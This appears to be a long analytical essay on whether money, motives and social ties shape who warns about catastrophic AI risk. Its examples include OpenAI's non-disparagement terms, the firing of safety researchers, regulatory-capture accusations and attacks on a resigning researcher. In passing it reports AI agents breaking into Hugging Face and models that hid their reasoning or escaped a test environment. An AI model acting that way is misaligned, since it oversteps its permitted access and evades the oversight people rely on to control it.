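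Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares by resigning, and thinks that resigning publicly would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. In a population of eight billion, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but it would improve the engineer's own chance of survival by only one in a million. Someone who believes the warnings could therefore easily stay at work, and colleagues who see this may conclude that the danger isn't so serious.

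Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the terms became public, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had refused to sign. Alexander writes that the refusal could have cost him $2 million. Kokotajlo later started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

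We know about Kokotajlo because he refused to sign, and the terms made it harder to learn what the people who did sign thought. Some of them may have left because they were alarmed, and others because they had a better offer. The silence of former OpenAI employees in the years before 2024 therefore doesn't show that they were content. This argument doesn't cover current staff, though they have their own reasons to be careful.

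### What happens to a concern at work

Companies can favour speed even when nobody stands to make a fortune. In 2017 OpenAI was still a non-profit with no shares to give out. Amodei, then an employee, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how OpenAI might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO.

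Hedley later told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not understand how the plan would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander adds that Amodei led a faction that cared about safety, that Brockman led a rival one that cared about business, and that Brockman's usually won.

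This account is one person's memory of meetings nine years earlier, and Amodei's side of that quarrel later founded a rival company. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that Brockman thought AI was safe, because someone who feared what a careless competitor might build could also be desperate to win. But it suggests that a company can push safety proposals aside without anyone having to argue that the danger is imaginary.

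Interviews at other technology companies suggest that Hedley's experience was not unusual. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they found it hard to quantify ethical problems when managers set them numerical goals. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they needed, and anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk.

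*It's about power* (2023), by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, reports similar limits on engineers, based on a survey of 115 people and interviews with 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many saw a problem but lacked the power to fix it, and insecure jobs and their employers' incentives discouraged them from trying.

Both studies mainly concern issues such as privacy, surveillance and fairness, and people whose employers dealt promptly with a complaint may have had less to tell an interviewer. Still, the studies are evidence for two of the four explanations, that deadlines and the fear of speaking up hold people back. The workers had noticed problems and often thought them serious, so motivated reasoning did not stop them from acting.

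### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each gave an account of what had happened. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

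Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. In the letter, she says that she asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, that the IT department failed to act, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He said he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He thought all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

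OpenAI gave a very different account, saying that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not specify the violations or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

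The two accounts agree on some of the facts. Wang agrees that she had access to the executive's email, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they communicated closely with outsiders. They disagree with OpenAI about whether any of this broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it, so both sides may be sincere. They also deny being the source of a leak to *The Information* about a model that was harder to monitor.

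It would help to know how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by people who do not work on safety. The researchers' explanation would become much more likely if, for example, a product manager had kept their job after sharing comparable material with a supplier, while OpenAI's would become much more likely if the company routinely dismisses people for such breaches.

Whoever is right, other employees may become more careful about speaking. The three say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but they are hardly neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a measurement. There is also some evidence that employees can voice certain worries safely. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company's chief scientist has publicly called for extreme caution. It seems acceptable at OpenAI to say that AI is dangerous, but perhaps not to give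 outsiders the details, which are most of what they need to judge the danger for themselves.

### Do incentives predict who worries?

Money alone doesn't determine what people believe about AI, since some people with a lot to lose are still worried. Kokotajlo is an obvious example. Another is Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic, according to Alexander. Hinton gave up a job at Google.

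Exceptions of this kind show that pay doesn't always override worries about safety, but they can't show that it has no effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom would be seriously worried if they owned no shares, and that owning shares stops 100 of those 300 from worrying. That would be a large effect, a third of the worried employees, but there would still be 200 left to sign letters and resign. To detect the effect, we would need to compare the whole workforce with similar people who own no shares.

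Academics are the closest available comparison group, and many of them are not worried either. In Field's survey, academics agreed almost as strongly as people in industry that catastrophic risks are overstated. The two groups differed by 0.30 points on the five-point scale, which could easily be chance with about 18 industry respondents. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.70 points. Gates's interviews also found no big difference between academia and industry. The reasons most AI researchers doubt the warnings are mostly ones that university researchers share.

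Academics could still have a motive to doubt the danger. They may depend on company grants or hope for a company job, and a professor who has spent 30 years on neural networks has a reputation that depends on them. Bengio thought that a scientist's self-image was enough to make the danger hard to face. But if every AI researcher has a motive to doubt the danger, motives can't explain why some of them doubt it and others don't. Bengio and LeCun disagree about it even though they had similar careers to protect.

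The surveys also include few people with large holdings in a frontier company, and those people are unusual. Anthropic has always attracted staff who were worried about AI, so their concern may reflect who chose to join, even if pay has reduced it. Motivated reasoning may be easier to find in what such people think of their own employer.

A researcher with valuable shares who worries about AI can still justify staying at a company by believing that rivals would be worse, or that the company is doing about as well as anyone could. Hubinger and Coxon shared much the same fear, but only Hubinger thought well of Anthropic's efforts. Hubinger may well be right, and people who trust a company are more likely to stay there. But a survey could look for bias by asking researchers at every company to rank all the companies on safety. If each group ranked its own employer first, most of the groups would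 be wrong.

### Does the trough fit AI in 2026?

Some of this year's strongest warnings came from employees who work with models that almost nobody else has seen, which seems to match the end of MacKenzie's graph for people closest to the work.

It is harder to identify who belongs in the trough in the middle of the graph. NASA's managers were up to a thousand times as optimistic as its engineers. But at AI companies, chief executives are among those warning of the risk, and Amodei's estimate of it is well above the typical researcher's. Ordinary users are not especially confident either, since most Americans want AI development to slow down. The groups most likely to be in the trough are firms that install AI agents and officials who buy them, but hardly anyone has surveyed them about catastrophic risk.

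The word "certainty" is also ambiguous when applied to AI. A missile engineer who doubted the guidance system thought the missile might miss. An AI engineer who doubts that the models are as capable as people say will find a takeover less likely, as Brooks did, while one who doubts that the company can control the models will find it more likely. Both know more than outsiders about how shaky the technology is, and both would count as uncertain in the trough model.

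Engineers' habit of noticing what is wrong with their own machines may explain why closeness to the work seemed to make builders calmer in 2017 and seems to make some of them more frightened now. The habit may hardly have changed, but the problems they notice have. In 2017 builders knew how embarrassingly little most AI systems could do. In 2026 an employee at a frontier company is more likely to know about a model that hid its reasoning or got out of a test environment.

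Selection could instead explain why insiders are worried, since worried people have been joining these companies for years. If insiders are worried because of what they have seen, outsiders should become more worried as they see the same models, whereas if selection is the cause, a new release should have little effect on outsiders. The November survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, fits the first explanation, but the researchers may have been responding to the many headlines that had appeared by then.

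Lahsen's warning about modellers applies here too. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so being close to a model did not guarantee knowing what it was doing.

### What a motive can and cannot tell you

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and one of its engineers tells you it is safe. If the engineer has nothing at stake, you might expect to hear this 95% of the time when the model is safe and only 20% of the time when it is dangerous. Your estimate should then fall to about 2%. If the engineer owns a fortune in shares, you might expect to hear it 80% of the time even when the model is dangerous, and your estimate should fall only to about 9%.

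The second engineer's word is very weak evidence that the model is safe, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. People who dismiss a builder's reassurance because of the builder's salary are justified in returning to their earlier view of the risk. They often go further and treat the salary as a reason to believe the model is dangerous.

A motive also matters less when someone gives an argument that other people can check. LeCun runs an AI company and would profit if investors gave up on large language models. But readers don't need to know that to assess his claim that Russell's coffee robot would never be given such a foolish objective. When a company says it has tested a secret model and found it safe, however, outsiders have to take its word for it, which is why it matters whether groups like METR get access.

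Feynman checked the Rocketdyne engineers' estimate of risk against the engines' record, rather than dismissing it because the engines were their own. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, including three times in the second half of that period, after engineers had fixed many of the early faults. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so the risk from such surprises alone was one in 500 per engine per flight, 20 times the Rocketdyne engineers' estimate of the total risk.

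## Do the people who warn have interests of their own?

People can also gain from warning about AI. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made this point with the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle had coined it 40 years earlier for two groups that favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers sold more when the legal shops were shut.

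In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are heads of AI companies, who would make more money if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

A financial interest doesn't show that someone is wrong about the dangers of AI, whether they build it or warn about it. But critics have made several more specific accusations against those who warn, and some of these accusations are better supported than others.

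### Does fear sell AI?

One accusation is that frightening people about AI also advertises it. In Alexander's summary of the argument, which he goes on to reject, a model clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to help run your business. When Anthropic revealed how good Mythos was at finding security flaws, it was both warning people and describing an impressive product.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday benefits technology companies by encouraging investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading. But they thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the investors and alarmed the people giving the warnings.

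Most leaders of the companies that profit most from AI have played down fears about it. We would expect them to spread those fears if fear helped sell AI in general.

| Leader | Company | What they have said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Said in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Was "not at all worried" in 2023 about human-level AI arriving |
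| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Called fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and said in 2024 that nothing due in the next year came close to such risks |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Said in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Has warned of extinction for more than a decade |
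| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, said in 2023 that he did not expect extinction, and called for a slowdown in 2026 |

Zuckerberg apparently thought that such warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Huang and Nadella were still trying to spread a more cheerful message in September 2026.

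This comparison counts against the idea that the whole industry promotes fear, but it doesn't rule out that some companies do. Nvidia sells chips across the industry and would lose sales if governments slowed AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on people believing that their own models are extraordinarily powerful, so they might gain from a warning that would hurt Nvidia.

Altman's record fits the narrower charge in one respect. Fear of AI helped OpenAI raise money in its early years, since some donors wanted powerful AI in careful hands. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to effective altruism, reportedly gave it $30 million in 2017. But Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In a September 2024 essay about the future of AI, he did not mention extinction, and the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits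 the following month. If the two men had been using fear to sell products, they would probably have used more of it once they had more to sell.

### Rules that shut out rivals

A more common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms in it, shapes rules for its own benefit. Andrew Ng, the researcher who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Like Andreessen, both men have invested in AI start-ups, so they could gain from lighter rules.

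A safety law can help large companies by placing a heavier burden on their smaller competitors. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company might willingly pay that amount to drive the small one out of the market.

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 is the best evidence that companies pick the rules that suit them. In May, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The next month, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken their AI law so that it would not automatically treat general-purpose systems as high-risk.

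The charge fits events in California less well. In 2024 the legislature passed a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which spared nearly all start-ups. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, now law, that puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic but not the small companies it is accused of trying to shut out.

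An exemption for small firms doesn't fully answer Ng's argument. Someone who releases an open-weight model cannot monitor its users or switch it off, so a law that required either would burden open developers of any size.

Amodei's September 2026 proposals are also open to suspicion, because he asked leading companies to agree to limit the rate of progress, and such an agreement could protect their lead. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, is suspicious for a different reason, calling the proposals "relatively toothless" and seeing no real sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. Weak rules would do little to keep out rivals, but a company might still welcome them if they replaced stricter ones.

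Warnings could concentrate the industry even if nobody intended it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and leave it in fewer hands. Some safety researchers share part of this concern. In a discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe*, Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI governance, complained that supporters of regulation had thought little about how regulatory capture might make catastrophe more likely. A captured regulator might, for example, certify the leading companies' models as safe and forbid anyone else to check.

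### Alexander's reply

On 15 October 2026 Alexander responded to claims that the AI companies' warnings are a plot to sell products, distract the public or capture regulators. He called all of these claims "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly stupid.

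His first reason relies partly on academics who expressed worry in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. He also cites people who left the companies, such as Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit and later estimated a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. This evidence shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but not that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Amodei's estimate is still above the typical researcher's.

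Companies may still exploit the fear even if people with no commercial interest share it. Dermatologists with nothing to sell correctly warn people about skin cancer, and sunscreen manufacturers repeat the warning because it sells sunscreen.

The second reason is stronger. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped to get rival organisations to cooperate. It is very unlikely that he said these things to benefit a company he would not found until 2021.

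But someone who was sincere in 2013 can still be self-interested in 2026, and some of the people who warned early also had commercial plans. In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in the same month he registered xAI, a company that would train them. He had been warning about AI for years, so he probably meant what he signed, but a pause would also have given his new company time to catch up.

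The warnings have hurt Anthropic's standing with the White House, which gives some support to Alexander's third reason. Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House in September, in which a Trump political adviser presented effective altruism as a cult and named Amodei as one of the people who built it. Some months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting with the president, and officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". A company trying to capture its regulators would not want to be in this position. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that frightening people about future AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it would probably lead to more of it.

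But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and this one might have made commercial sense. Anthropic was preparing for a record-breaking stock market flotation while Trump's allies were attacking it. Alexander's three reasons together make a plot very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against mixed motives, such as those of an executive who sincerely fears AI and also concludes that the best response is to build it first.

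Alexander defends a version of that response in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about AI should stop building it whatever their rivals do, and that their worried employees should quit. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be as far ahead as possible. Under this plan, which he admits is dangerous, they would stop together shortly before reaching superintelligence, use their lead for safety research, and release the result just before careless rivals catch up.

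Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a long-standing admirer of Alexander, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race for AI, because in both cases people decide that they are the good side and must therefore build the dangerous machine first. His summary leaves out Alexander's preference for a worldwide pause, which makes the plan sound more reckless than it is. But until the companies reach the point where they are supposed to stop, their engineers do the same work under both plans. Outsiders will learn whether the sincerity changes what a company does only if one that is ahead gives up its lead.

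### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Even sincere warnings could do harm. Richards and colleagues, whose 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine called AI's existential risk an illusion, think most people who raise the alarm have good intentions but have not considered the side effects. One of the four writers works at Google, so this charge comes from people who build AI as well as critics of the industry.

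They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and the public can follow only so many issues, so making extinction risk a global priority must take something away from work on surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions or job losses. They also think that measures against existential risk can hinder this work directly. A rule against open release, for instance, might prevent a rogue AI but could make it harder to inspect models or break up monopolies. They don't think that work on present harms gets in the way of reducing existential risk.

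Richards and colleagues say that some research on extinction should continue, but they object to ranking extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies a life of religious devotion. The comparison would be fair if people were worrying about a one-in-a-billion chance, but many AI researchers put it at 5% or 10%. It is also doubtful that attention to extinction takes away from present harms but not the reverse. If attention is limited, a government that gives all of it to biased hiring software has none left for agents that break into computers. Some work, such as better cybersecurity, helps with both present harms and extinction risk, which is a reason to doubt that the two compete very much.

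*Nature*'s editors were blunter. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their 2023 verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned people to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' news would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

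Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three or four of 69 effects would look real by chance even if none existed. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the threshold, and they did not find it in the third and largest experiment.

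The result is more convincing because at least one of the researchers was unsympathetic to the warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces a post in which Hoes announced the findings and called existential risk "sci-fi doom".

However, the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and people can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. Richards and colleagues worried mainly about laws, budgets and research time, where people do have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites arguments that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

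The evidence about laws is thinner and comes from what politicians have done. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophe. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They concede that warnings could cause some distraction, and that Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety concentrated on existential risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but readers can check these examples.

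Campaigners have their own reasons to talk about present harms. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public, whereas lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raised concern. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they were looking for effective messages. Their conclusion may already be out of date, because ten months later Coxon's resignation and warning about extinction drew enormous attention.

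### Grants, jobs and friends

The last accusation concerns people who make their living from warning about AI. Sacks calls their organisations the "Doomer Industrial Complex", using a hostile label for people who expect disaster. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports his claim that groups linked to effective altruism are pushing for rules that would weaken the United States against its competitors.

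Much of the field's money comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has paid for safety research, advocacy, scholarships and some of the studies that measure how worried people are. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

The people involved know each other well. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela is now married to Karnofsky and is president of Anthropic. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists, although Dario is widely considered an important figure in the movement's early days, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes.

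In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A young person might discover the subject on a forum, get a grant from a funder who reads the same forum, and later judge a competition for newcomers. Even if everyone involved is honest, the field could end up with too few people who think the danger is small, because someone who reached that conclusion would have little reason to apply for another grant.

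It is reasonable to suspect that foundation funding biases safety researchers, much as working for a chemical company can bias toxicologists. This suspicion has hardly been tested. A good test would compare the risk estimates of safety researchers who depend on grants with those of similar researchers who have permanent university posts.

There is some evidence that funding does not determine people's conclusions. Open Philanthropy paid for the eight-week debate that failed to persuade the sceptics, and the researchers published the result. The safety experts McLean interviewed also disagreed with each other about a great deal. Staff at safety organisations do need people to believe there is a problem, but anyone who wants only a good income can earn far more by training models.

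Critics on the left and right disagree about whose interests effective altruism serves. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding their wealth. The White House memo accuses it of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families".

### The campaign against Coxon

These accusations became personal in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Within two days, the conservative site Townhall said the story had become "a lot more complicated" (Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026)).

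The fullest early attack came from Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon was a long-time believer who had joined the industry to change it from inside, rather than a programmer who became alarmed by his work. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at a London college for political technology that had reportedly received effective altruist money. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though Goertzel concedes that public records no longer confirm the figure. Goertzel also grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that Coxon is technically very capable.

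If Goertzel is right about the dates, Coxon's fear is weaker evidence about what people learn inside AI companies, because he was already afraid before he joined one. But it would also be harder to see his resignation as marketing for Anthropic or as something he did for money. If he gave up even $2 million in shares, the scholarship was worth about 1% of that.

On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known safety researcher, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. RedState repeated the story the next day,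 writing that "the receipts" had dropped (Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help* (2026)).

If the report is accurate, Coxon misled people about having help, and they have reason to be more careful with claims that only he can confirm. But others can confirm his main claims. Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed his account, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not he had a publicist.

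By then the government had joined in. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Some critics of that effort told Forlini (2026), for *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that the attacks were themselves a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

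In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading the attacks. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine existed before Coxon resigned and rose sharply just afterward.

Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to people connected with the White House, Andreessen's firm, or political groups such as Leading the Future. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future. OpenAI has been accused of stirring up fear to win regulation, yet its president has been funding a group that opposes regulation. Other accounts had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype.

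Johnston is a party to this dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, and his investigation appeared in Model Republic, a newsletter critical of the industry's political efforts. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI.

Johnston has good evidence that industry figures took part, since anyone can look up who posted what, but much weaker evidence that they coordinated. A resignation thread with 173 million views would have provoked many opponents at once even if none of them had spoken to each other. He also searched for attacks on safety advocates but not for posts supporting them, and that second search might have found a similar network of funders and professional campaigners.

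In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) claims to have found that second network, alleging that effective altruists planned a campaign through political committees, charities and research groups for a government-imposed slowdown. Shared funders and friends make cooperation easier, but they are weak evidence of a plan, for the same reason that a burst of posts is. Messages, contracts or payments showing that people agreed in advance what to say would be much stronger evidence against either side.

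## What do the charges of naivety and arrogance claim, and do they hold?

The two sides also call each other naive and arrogant. These charges differ from the charge of self-interest, since an honest person with nothing to gain can still be naive, and arrogance doesn't make a person wrong. Some of the charges include a claim about AI that people can check, but others would not be evidence about AI even if they were true.

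| Charge | Aimed at | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive about the technology | People who warn | Whether AI has gained the abilities they expected |
| Naive about engineering | People who warn | Whether engineers find and fix dangerous faults in time |
| Naive about society | People who warn | Whether laws and safety habits keep up with AI |
| Arrogant about the future | Both sides | How their earlier forecasts turned out |
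| Naive about systems they cannot inspect | Builders | Whether builders know what their systems are doing and can stop them |
| Arrogant in risking other people's lives | Builders | Whether they believe in the danger, and whether the people at risk agreed to it |

### Zuckerberg and Musk

In July 2017, soon after Elon Musk called for governments to regulate AI, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a live broadcast that he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed AI with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) reports that Zuckerberg then posted about the good AI could do and mentioned a Facebook paper that had won an award at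 a leading computer vision conference.

The award showed that Facebook employed good researchers, but not how much Zuckerberg understood. Even a fair test of his knowledge would not have settled the argument. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, knew as much about neural networks as anyone and was no more worried than Zuckerberg.

Musk had also given an example that people could judge without knowing anything about him. In a Werner Herzog documentary, he imagined an investment fund that tells its AI to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI buys shares in defence companies, bets against consumer goods companies, and starts a war. This is a clear case of a badly chosen objective, but Musk did not explain how a trading program would start a war.

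Zuckerberg called the warnings "irresponsible" because of their effects, saying that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Stuart Russell objects to this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity" and adds that accidents can also destroy a technology's benefits. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

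Warnings can still do harm. Suppose they delay driverless cars by a year and 10,000 people die because of the delay. With eight billion people alive, the warnings would save more lives on average than the delay took if they cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800,000. But if the danger is imaginary, those 10,000 people die for no reason. So we have to judge whether a warning is likely to be true before we can decide whether it is irresponsible.

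### Do builders know best?

In 2017 most of the well-known builders sided with the doubters, who appealed to experience. Rodney Brooks complained that the people giving warnings did not work in AI. Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning, told *Wired* that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI". Oren Etzioni compared Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms because they did not understand the machines.

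Russell answered Etzioni with his own list of people who had raised concerns: Bill Gates, I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Nobody could call them unqualified to discuss AI, so the list disproves the claim that only ignorant people worry. But as an appeal to authority, it can't show that they were right.

By September 2026 many builders were giving warnings, and the people who agreed with them were now the ones appealing to experience. Jacob Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts said such things. Doubters now had a reason to question whether builders know best, though some still appealed to experience when it helped their case. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026)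 presented Kaplan's long career in AI as a reason to listen to him.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere. But he goes further than most, saying that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them "less reliable commentators, not more".

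Forecasting records let us test this claim, and it fails for predictions about AI's abilities. In Benjamin Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, AI experts and company leaders did better than outsiders. Working in industry also can't be the only source of the worry, since the 2024 survey that Alexander cites found plenty of it among a mostly academic group.

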